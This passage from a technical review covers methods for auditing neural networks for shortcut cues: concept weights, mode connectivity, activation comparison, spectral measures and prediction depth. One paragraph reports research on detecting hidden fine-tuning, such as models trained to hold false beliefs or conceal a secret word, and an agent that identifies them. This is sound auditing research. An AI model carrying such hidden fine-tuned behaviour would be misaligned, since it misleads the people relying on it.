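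The strength of the connection from concept *s* to a later concept *t* is then a product of weights:

*w*(*s*→*t*) = ( Σ *d*ₛˡ ) · *e*ₜ

where *d*ₛˡ is what concept *s* adds to the output of layer *l*, *e*ₜ is the direction that concept *t* detects, and the sum covers the layers between them. If what *s* writes points in the direction that *t* reads, *s* tends to switch *t* on.

Computing *w* takes no images once the transcoder exists. But thousands of concepts share a space with far fewer dimensions, so many of their directions overlap by accident, and two concepts can have a large *w* even though they are hardly ever active together. The study corrects for this with activation data:

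*ŵ*(*s*→*t*) = (share of cases in which both are active) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

To check whether the connections matter, the researchers took 50 random ImageNet classes and, for each class, fixed the ten most strongly connected concepts at their average values. The table gives the mean accuracy on those classes for three networks: CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINO, trained on unlabeled images; and one trained on ImageNet's labels.

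| Concepts fixed at their average | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the largest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten most often active together with the target | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten with the largest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In CLIP, removing the concepts identified with the corrected weights lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for those identified with the raw weights. Removing concepts at random raised accuracy by 6 points, so a 12-point change isn't much above the noise. Weights and activation data were each fairly weak alone and much better in combination, though the advantage was smaller in DINO. This is discouraging for an auditor who hoped to work from weights alone.

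The study then uses both quantities to look for shortcuts. For a given class, it finds the concept that most influences the class score. It compares the weight connecting each earlier concept to that one with how often the two are active together on images of the class. If the weight is strong and the two are often active together, the study treats the earlier concept as a proper part of the class. If they are often active together but the weight is weak, the network detects the earlier concept but doesn't use it. A strong weight with rare co-activation marks the earlier concept as spurious, because the network relies on something that seldom accompanies the object.

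In the ImageNet-trained network, this rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by other means. It is encouraging that the rule found known cues automatically, but two classes are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate.

Looking for shortcuts among strong raw weights between concepts that are rarely active together will probably produce some false positives, because accidental overlap produces the same pattern. Correcting each weight by multiplying it by the co-activation rate doesn't solve this, because it moves every rare concept down the ranking. For example, a bird-feeder concept with a raw weight of 10 that is active alongside the hummingbird concept in 2 percent of cases gets a corrected weight of 0.2, while a wing concept with a raw weight of 1 and co-activation in 60 percent of cases gets 0.6.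 Some rare concepts are also legitimate evidence. The red throat of one hummingbird species appears in few hummingbird pictures, but a network is right to use it.

The rule would miss a cue that is nearly always present. If every picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, the arm concept co-activates frequently, and the rule treats it as a proper part of the class. The researchers reduce this risk by combining images from three datasets, so that what counts as rare doesn't depend on a single dataset. The useful images are labeled disambiguating examples, which show the object without the cue. An auditor who has only the original training data can't supply them.

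The study also tests a repair on a linear classifier that uses CLIP's activations to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It traces which concepts influence the decision on images with water backgrounds and on images with land backgrounds, then removes every concept that appears in only one of the two lists. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 71 percent, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98 to 95 percent. The same procedure with sparse autoencoders reached 53 or 56 percent, depending on the type of autoencoder. Removing the same number of strongly active concepts at random lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22 percent, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed.

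No one has to interpret the concepts, but the procedure does need a background label for each image. It also assumes that the concepts for recognising birds appear in both lists. If every waterbird in the data were on water, a concept for webbed feet would appear only in the water list, and the procedure would remove it along with the concept for waves.

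## Comparing the model with others trained on the same task

The methods so far examine one network at a time. An auditor with other networks trained on the same task, or with the data and computing power to train some, can also check whether they all learned the same rule. These *sibling* models may differ only in their random seeds, like McCoy's 100 BERT runs. Comparing their weights requires no disambiguating examples.

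### The path between two sets of weights

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the complete weights of two networks with the same design. For any α between 0 and 1, the mixture

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

is also a set of weights for a network of that design, and running it on labelled data gives a loss *L*(θ(α)). As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixtures form a straight line from one network to the other. The *barrier height* is the largest amount by which the loss along the way exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

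BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ *L*(θ(α)) − α*L*(θ₁) − (1 − α)*L*(θ₂) ]

Two networks are *linearly connected* if the barrier height between them is close to zero. Juneja and colleagues use a stricter measure, the *convexity gap*, which is the greatest barrier height on any section of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss never exceeds the 0.5 at the ends, so the barrier height is 0. But between the second and fourth points it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and falls again, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The barrier height misses this ridge between two low regions because the loss is higher at both ends of the line.

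### Two clusters of BERT runs

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between each pair of McCoy's 100 runs. They used 512 ordinary MNLI examples and computed the loss at every tenth of the line between the two runs' weights, which took 114 hours of GPU time. A clustering algorithm then grouped runs with small gaps between them into clusters of 88 and 12. The two clusters behaved very differently on HANS, the diagnostic set McCoy had used.

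| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, shared words without implication | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The result didn't depend on having many examples. With 256 examples instead of 512, every run stayed in the same cluster, and the correlation between a run's position relative to the clusters and its HANS accuracy still had a magnitude of 0.65. With barrier height in place of the convexity gap, the magnitude was 0.49. Gaps in the loss on the training set also predicted HANS accuracy well, so the auditor doesn't need held-out data. Even the plain distance between two sets of weights separated the runs into similar clusters. Distance is a sensible first check because it requires no data and almost no compute.

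Juneja and colleagues also tested *sharpness*, which is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Some researchers expect networks with low sharpness to generalise better. Here sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and cluster membership predicted it much better.

The clusters may simply separate better runs from worse ones. Their ordinary test accuracy differs by only half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. This explanation is more plausible for a second task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The clusters there were 7 standard deviations apart on ordinary questions and only 2.4 apart on a diagnostic set with reordered words, so an auditor could have separated them by ordinary test scores alone. Juneja and colleagues also measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same examples, so the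 two measurements aren't independent.

Another part of HANS tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. The MNLI runs that made this mistake less often tended to be in the smaller cluster, which did worse on the shared-words test, and they tended to have lower MNLI accuracy. So the clusters follow different rules of thumb. Runs in the larger cluster use sentence structure, but incorrectly, while runs in the smaller one treat a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

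Models trained on the same task don't always form separate clusters. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters on MNLI, and neither did BERT when the researchers trained only the final layer before fine-tuning the rest. A single cluster doesn't rule out a shortcut, because if every run learns the same one, as nearly all of McCoy's did on some HANS examples, there is no second group to reveal it.

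### What a missing connection means

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, propose a general explanation for such clusters. They call a network *invariant* to a property of its inputs if changing that property at random doesn't raise the loss:

*L*(original data) = average over values *c* of *L*(data with the property set to *c*)

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same properties. In the biography example, the gender rule is invariant to profession and the profession rule is invariant to gender, so they are dissimilar. However, the definition is coarse. A rule that selects only women who are nurses and a rule that selects anyone who is a woman or a nurse both depend on gender and profession, so they count as similar, although they disagree about every female professor and every male nurse.

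Checking invariance directly requires disambiguating examples, which are inputs with the property changed. Lubana and colleagues offer a way to avoid needing them. They conjecture that two low-loss networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries in their design. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, some with a small box whose position indicated the class and some without it. No straight low-loss path connected a network that used the box to one that didn't. Curved low-loss paths did connect them, so only straight paths are informative.

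A small network with two hidden units shows why the allowance for symmetries matters and why the converse of the conjecture is false. Each unit computes a weighted sum of gender *g* and profession *p*, and the output is a weighted sum of the two units. The loss is the usual one for a two-class classifier, measured on the ambiguous biographies, where *g* = *p*.

| Network | Unit 1 (output weight) | Unit 2 (output weight) | Output | Loss |
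|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2*g* (2) | 0 (0) | 4*g* | 0.018 |
| Gender, units swapped | 0 (0) | 2*g* (2) | 4*g* | 0.018 |
| Profession | 2*p* (2) | 0 (0) | 4*p* | 0.018 |
| Halfway between the two gender networks | *g* (1) | *g* (1) | 2*g* | 0.127 |
| Halfway between gender and profession | *g* + *p* (2) | 0 (0) | 2*g* + 2*p* | 0.018 |

The two gender networks compute the same function but have a barrier of 0.109 between them. There is no barrier between the gender and profession networks, even though they follow different rules. An auditor who compared the raw weights would get both cases wrong.

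Reordering the units of one gender network removes the false barrier. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights rarely need this reordering. When Juneja and colleagues used an algorithm to match neurons across BERT runs, it left the neurons in their original order. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections typically require either shared early training or explicitly aligned neurons.

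Transformers have further symmetries. An attention layer multiplies a matrix of query weights *Q* by a matrix of key weights *K*, and for any invertible matrix *U*,

(*QU*ᵀ)(*KU*⁻¹)ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ

so infinitely many pairs of matrices do the same job. Lubana and colleagues expected symmetries other than reordering to matter little for networks that ordinary training produces. For transformers that now looks doubtful. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, took several kinds of symmetry into account and found lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained vision transformers. The right alignment also depends on the design. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, rules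 out most choices of *U*.

In practice, an auditor can show only that no alignment tried so far removes the barrier. It is also hard to know how large a barrier to expect, and a threshold from one family of models may not suit another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that barriers stayed low for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights but were much higher for OLMo-7B, which is similar in size to the largest of these.

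The absence of a barrier is also weak evidence. Lubana and colleagues say that two rules of similar complexity may be linearly connected, as in the table. A study by Yunis and others, reprinted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), examined groups of accurate networks with low loss everywhere between them. All the networks in a group had only a small number of correct predictions in common.

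### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in place

The conjecture is useful when someone has fine-tuned a model on clean data to remove a shortcut and the auditor wants to know whether the fine-tuning worked. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, 60 percent of which had the box, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. The table gives the fine-tuned networks' accuracy on four versions of the test set. A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10 percent, or chance, in the last.

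| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a small step size | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean images but still followed the box whenever there was one. The clean images were not disambiguating data, because they contained no boxes and so fine-tuning never penalized the network for following them. This may also explain why retraining the last layer did much worse here than in Kirichenko's experiments, which used data where the cue was present but unrelated to the label.

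Networks fine-tuned with small or medium step sizes generally remained linearly connected to the originals. Those fine-tuned with a large step size lost that connection and had stopped using the box. An auditor with both versions of a model can therefore measure the barrier between them on the original training data. If there is none, the repair may have changed very little, and a good score on clean data shouldn't count as evidence that it worked.

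The method in the last row forces the network away from its old solution. It trains on the clean images while raising the loss on the line back to the original weights, and it also pulls together the average activations for images with and without the cue. The second part is necessary. When the cue was a picture of clothing attached to 80 percent of the training images, a network trained without this part reached 71.3 percent accuracy on images without the cue but only 20.1 percent when the correct cue was present. A loss barrier had appeared between the new and original weights, but the network had learned another wrong rule, which was to answer against the cue.

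### Which cluster is right

The main limit of comparing weights is that the clusters show that models differ, but not which models learned the intended rule. Cluster size doesn't show this either. On MNLI, the small cluster did worse on sentences with shared words. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether an English sentence is acceptable, one run out of 48 was separate from the rest, and it did best on sentences from new sources. It scored 0.576 on these, compared with an average of 0.537 for the others, although they were level on ordinary test sentences. An auditor who discarded the outlier would have discarded the best model. There may also be no acceptable cluster. Even the better MNLI cluster did worse than guessing on the shared-word examples.

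So the auditor needs some other knowledge to label the clusters, and there are several places to get it:

- Unlabelled inputs on which the clusters disagree, provided that people can label a few of them.
- A model with a known rule. The auditor could train one on data where the cue is random and see which cluster it joins. It might join neither, because different training data can also move a model to a new region.
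- An internal explanation of one model per cluster, such as a list of the sparse features behind its decisions. The clusters reduce the work from 100 models to two, and the features that differ between them are the natural ones to read first.

Even without any of these, a split among the models indicates that the training procedure is underspecified, so a model may be unsound even if others trained the same way were sound.

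### Comparing activations instead of weights

An auditor can compare two networks' activations on the same inputs without matching up their neurons, even if the networks have different designs. But the comparison depends heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses.

One approach, *model stitching*, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that the combination can be as accurate as the second network alone even when the two networks represent different information. Researchers have often taken such accuracy as evidence that the information is similar. The paper used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a fixed colour for each digit, and joined a network that recognised colour to one that recognised shape. The combination was more accurate than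 the shape network alone. The first network could even be replaced with ten clusters of random noise, one for each digit, because the joining layer only has to send each cluster to the right place, however the clusters arose. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to ignoring what each network is invariant to, and proposes a version that accounts for it.

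Measures that compare activations directly can do better with suitable inputs. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of networks on data with an artificial cue, varying how often the cue gave away the label from group to group. They then scored 24 similarity measures on how reliably they rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. For one image network, 17 measures scored at least 0.97, but for BERT on film reviews the best scored 0.64. All the tests used inputs with random cues, which often disagreed with the labels, so an auditor with only ambiguous data couldn't repeat them.

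Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the observation that any single comparison of activations also picks up differences that have nothing to do with the rule. They therefore compare whole families of networks:

1. For each of the two models, find the parts that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Make variants of each model by switching off or altering those parts. The variants all use the same algorithm as the original.
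3. Record the activations of the variants on the same inputs. Define the distance between two variants by how badly a linear formula predicts the activations of one from those of the other, in both directions.
4. Count how often a variant is closer to another variant of its own model than to a variant of the other model.

If the two models use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own relatives only about half the time. With two such comparisons in each of *n* rounds, and *s* the number in which the relative is closer, the score is

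congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Over 100 rounds, *s* = 110 gives 0.90 and *s* = 199 gives 0.01. Two models are *congruent* if their activations can't be told apart in this way.

Sun and Toneva's first test is close to the auditor's problem. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All the transformers were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. In a second test, language models had to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. Congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which is consistent with earlier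 findings that the families solve this task differently.

To use this method to detect shortcuts, an auditor would compare the suspect model with one known to use the intended concept. The auditor doesn't have to describe either algorithm, but step 1 requires someone to have located the parts that matter, which is a large share of the work of interpreting a model. Ambiguous data could again make different models look the same. For example, the two networks from the earlier comparison of cue heads have activations (3*g*, *p*) and (*g*, 3*p*). When *g* = *p*, these become (3*g*, *g*) and (*g*, 3*g*), so a linear formula converts each into the other exactly, apart from noise. The distance is then close to zero, although one network follows gender and the other follows profession. The sorting and counting networks were compared on lists of numbers, which had no such perfect correlation to make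 them look alike.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Even an auditor with no siblings often has the model from which the suspect one was fine-tuned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer:

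δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − base activations)

They interpret δ in two ways. The first is to insert δ into a simple prompt and see which words the model predicts next. The second is *steering*, which adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words predicted with the first method included "Culinary". With steering, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

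Tests of this method used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, some fine-tuned for the study and others by other researchers. The models had been trained to treat false facts as true, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or avoid revealing a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the predicted words and steered text, could send the models five prompts, and had to describe the fine-tuning. It identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

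The method detects whatever the fine-tuning examples have in common. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along δ with the base model's values, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning text, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. The 91 percent figure therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, and finding no trace in a model trained on more varied data would be weak evidence that it had learned no shortcut.

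Whether δ reveals a shortcut depends partly on whether the cue is constant or varies with the label. In the insecure-code example, malice accompanied every training example, and δ should show a constant cue like this. In three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the agent noticed the bad training data or odd behaviour without asking the models anything. In the biographies, however, gender varies with the label. If fine-tuning strengthened the gender signal, it would push activations one way for women and the opposite way for men, and the two shifts would roughly cancel in the average. The trace would probably show only that the model had trained on biographies of professors and nurses, which the auditor already knew. Averaging separately over texts about women and about men would avoid the cancellation, but only an auditor who already suspected gender would think to do it. Even that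 would find nothing in the classifier that Marks and colleagues trained, because they changed only the final layer, which left all earlier activations the same.

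## Predicting failure from summary measurements

Most of the methods described so far produce something a person has to interpret, such as a picture, a list of features or a cluster of models. Some researchers instead reduce a network to a few numbers and use them to predict how well it will do on new data. This is hard to do successfully, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for interpretability. It also matters which failures a number predicts, because only some kinds of poor generalisation involve a cue.

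| What the number measures | Data it needs | What it predicted in tests | Was that reliance on a cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unevenly the weights stretch their inputs | None | Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks | No |
| The shape of each class's activations | Labelled examples like the training data | Accuracy on new classes, with a new final layer | No |
| How early in the network the answer settles | Labelled training examples | Failure when an easy cue is missing or changed | Yes, for easy cues |
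| Where a language model's attention goes | Ordinary examples and a guess at the possible rules | Which of two rules the model follows | Yes, in effect |

### Numbers from the weights alone

Multiplying by a layer's weights stretches activations more in some directions than in others. For a weight matrix *W* with *N* rows, the eigenvalues λ of

*X* = *W*ᵀ*W* / *N*

measure the squared amount of stretching along different directions. Before training, when the weights are random, all the eigenvalues fall within a limited range. After training, a few are usually much larger than the rest, and the density of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as a power law:

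ρ(λ) ∝ 1/λᵅ

Such a distribution is *heavy-tailed*, and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) proposed using these exponents to predict which of several similar networks would have the best test accuracy, without looking at the test data. The theory is that training builds correlations into the weights and better networks have smaller exponents.

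Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested the idea on hundreds of published models. One of their main scores averages over the *L* layers of a network, giving more weight to layers with a large top eigenvalue:

α̂ = (1/*L*) Σ αₗ log λₘₐₓ,ₗ

Across 19 image classifiers of the ResNet family, the rank correlation between this score and the reported ImageNet results had a magnitude of 0.89. For the sum of the squared weights, a much simpler measure, the magnitude was 0.79. In three smaller series of four to six models each, it was 0.93 or 1 for the score, but it was also 1 for the sum of squares in two of them. Models in a series differ mainly in size, and larger ones tend to be more accurate, so ranking them is easier than choosing between two runs of the same design. Martin and colleagues say that they don't aim to evaluate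 a single model, but an auditor often has only one.

The main later criticism comes partly from the same group. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, whose authors include Mahoney, write that these measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification. They derive a related one from the final layer only. If λ₁ to λₘ are the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* for that layer, it is

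*F* = ½ log( arithmetic mean of the λs / geometric mean of the λs ) + constant

and a lower *F* should mean a better network. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for a large set of ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the evidence from language models is thin.

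However, neither *F* nor the older measures predicted accuracy for vision transformers, or for networks that randomly switch off units just before the final layer during training. When Wilson and colleagues followed image classifiers through training, a more general version of *F* tracked test error closely. But they had to set one of its constants using the point in training at which test error was lowest, which an auditor without test data couldn't do.

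Even a perfect version of such a measure would not detect shortcuts, because it predicts accuracy on data that contain the cue. Suppose that, on ordinary test data, one classifier identifies the profession in 90 percent of biographies without using gender, while another guesses it from gender and is right in 95 percent. A measure that perfectly predicted accuracy on these data would rank the second classifier higher, even though it relies on the shortcut.

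The eigenvalues also don't show which feature a network relies on, which an auditor needs to know. In the earlier example of two biography classifiers, network A relied on gender and had final weights proportional to (3, 1), while network B relied on profession and had (1, 3). In both cases *W*ᵀ*W* is 3² + 1² = 10, so every measure based on eigenvalues gives the two networks the same score. More generally, the eigenvalues don't change if the incoming activations swap places or rotate together. They measure how much the layer stretches its inputs but not what the stretched directions represent. Shortcuts may tend to leave a typical pattern in the eigenvalues, but correlations with benchmark accuracy are not evidence of one. Sharpness, another summary measurement, was a poor predictor of the failures of McCoy's BERT runs.

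### The shape of each class's activations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) study activations instead. They run a classifier on labelled images like those in its training set and record the activations in the last hidden layer, where each class forms a cloud of points. They then measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Some of the same researchers had developed this approach to track how networks learn in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025).

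To measure separability, imagine projecting the clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. Let *N*crit be the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate them at least half the time. Clouds that are far apart and compact stay separable in very few dimensions, so a low *N*crit means that they are easy to separate. It depends on the number of clouds, *P*, and on three properties of the clouds:

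*N*crit = *PD* / ( Ψ(1 + 1/*R*²) )

- *D*, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud varies.
- *R*, the effective radius, is the size of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network has squeezed out variation within the classes without making them easier to separate.

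All three are weighted toward the points that would determine where the boundary goes. For two clouds with *D* = 10, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, *N*crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving *D* reduces it to about 6. Compression therefore makes the training classes easier to separate. But among networks that had learned those classes well, those with lower *D* and Ψ tended to do worse on other classes.

The researchers found this by training five families of image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser, the step size, the random seed and the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on its training images and between 88 and 95 percent on ordinary test images. They then froze each network, trained a new linear layer on the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy. Both *D* and Ψ predicted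 this accuracy consistently, while CIFAR-10 test accuracy and simple statistics such as the share of inactive units predicted it weakly and inconsistently. The measures worked about as well when computed on training images as on test images, so an auditor wouldn't need held-out data.

Chou and colleagues call this out-of-distribution performance, a term an auditor could easily misread. A shortcut makes a network give wrong answers on its original task when the cue changes, whereas here the task itself changed and the network was given a new final layer. A network could retain plenty of information useful for CIFAR-100 and still ignore it when classifying CIFAR-10. In the Waterbirds experiments, for example, a network that relied on the background had also learned to recognise the birds.

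One of their tests kept the original classes and final layer and altered the images with noise, fog or changes in brightness. Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor there, and the link with compression did not hold. Noise and fog are not cues, so this negative result doesn't settle how the measures would do on shortcuts, but the test is the closest of their experiments to the auditor's situation.

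Chou and colleagues also tested the measures on published models. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that whichever set had clearly higher *D* and Ψ would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions, again with a new linear layer. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the gap was within the margin of error, which left 14 architectures and 126 comparisons.

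| Rule for choosing between the two sets | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher *D* and Ψ | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%) |

The study compares its measures with ImageNet accuracy, which is an easy baseline to beat because it was right in 37 percent of cases over all 20 architectures. The middle row, calculated from the study's own results, is a harder comparison. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so most of their success would have come from avoiding the newer training recipes. They correctly identified the one architecture for which the newer weights were better on nearly every dataset, but they were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62 to 76 percent of cases.

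Chou and colleagues argue that low *D* and Ψ indicate reliance on a small set of features, which would fit with shortcut learning. They didn't test this on networks with a known cue, and it may not hold in general. A network that classified animals by their surroundings might use dozens of features of grass, sand and water, which could give its clouds a high dimension. The measures also can't distinguish network A from network B on the ambiguous biographies. The two networks' clouds differ only in the order of the two units, so *D*, *R* and Ψ are identical.

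### How early the answer settles

*Prediction depth* is more directly connected with cues. Robert Baldock and others introduced it in 2021 to measure how difficult an example is for a network. To compute it, take the activations for an example *x* at layer *k* and find the training examples whose activations at that layer are most similar. The most common label among these neighbours is the layer's prediction, *f*ₖ(*x*). The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes:

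PD(*x*) = smallest *k* such that *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every later layer *i*

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use this to look for shortcuts, with 29 neighbours at each layer. They argue that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended concept, and that networks detect easy features in their early layers. If a network settles on its predictions for many examples of a difficult task within the first few layers, it has probably learned an easier cue instead.

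They first added a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, placing it in a different position for each of the ten classes. The network trained on these images settled on its predictions for them at an average depth of 1.06 layers, compared with 5.25 for a network trained on the original images. On test images without the patch, the patch-trained network was about 8 percent accurate, compared with about 98 percent for the other network.

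The same approach worked on a cue that nobody had planted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the condition. In a 121-layer network, many X-rays settled as early as layer 4 or layer 40. Heatmaps for the early layers highlighted chest drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUROC was 94 when the sick patients had drains and 74 when they didn't. The clusters of early-settling X-rays appeared after one pass through the training data, when the problem was not visible in the network's accuracy.

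An auditor can compute prediction depth from the training examples and their labels, but deciding what depth to expect is harder. The formal definition of a harmful cue compares how hard the task is in the training data with how hard it is once the link between cue and label is broken, and that comparison needs disambiguating examples. Without them, Murali and colleagues rely on general knowledge. They reason that a network shouldn't be able to detect collapsed lungs in four layers because radiologists find them hard to spot.

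That reasoning fails when the intended concept is easy. Murali and colleagues built images with one picture above another, where the top picture was the cue and the bottom one was the intended concept. The two always agreed in training. The researchers then blanked out the top half to see what the network had learned. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths for each kind of picture on its own.

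| Cue (top) | Intended concept (bottom) | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with the cue blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

In the rows that pair digits with clothing and with photographs, both networks appear to have classified by the digit. Both should therefore settle their examples early, and their depth plots could look much the same. But the digit is the shortcut cue in one dataset, where accuracy falls to chance without it, and the intended concept in the other, where the network is almost perfectly accurate. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only from the task description, and would reject a good model by treating early settling as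 proof of a shortcut.

In the last row, cue and concept are almost equally easy. The average is 68.78 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs, because some runs relied more on the patch and others more on the digit. The biographies may be a similar case. Words like "she" and "nurse" are both easy to detect in the first layer of a language model, so early settling would be expected whichever kind of word the model relied on.

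Late settling doesn't guarantee a good model either. Some cues take a lot of processing to detect, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan, and a network that relied on one might show no early peak. Murali and colleagues would expect a cue that is harder than the concept to be harmless, but they tested this with much harder cues, and blanking out a cue is a weaker test than making it contradict the concept. Lubana and colleagues tested a fine-tuned network that did well without the cue but failed when the cue was in the wrong place.

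An auditor can get a similar warning without examining the suspect network. Murali and colleagues trained a group of simple linear models on the same datasets and found that the average uncertainty of their predictions was 0.107 for the characters with patches and 1.04 for those without. If a linear model can solve a supposedly difficult task, the data contain an easy feature. That raises suspicion about every network trained on the data, but it doesn't show which of them used the feature.

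### Attention patterns on familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, come closest to the auditor's question. They trained many small transformers on data consistent with two different rules, then tried to predict which rule each had learned using only ordinary inputs. The main task was classifying strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under the *counting* rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the *nesting* rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither, while the test strings, such as "))((", satisfied only the counting rule.

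Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule exactly and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A further 18 models accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified about half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

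To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. A head gives each earlier position a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. They looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. They searched for heads whose weights distinguished positions where the string already had too many closing brackets from all other positions. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant ordinary strings.

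Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68 percent had the head, so its absence was much weaker evidence than its presence.

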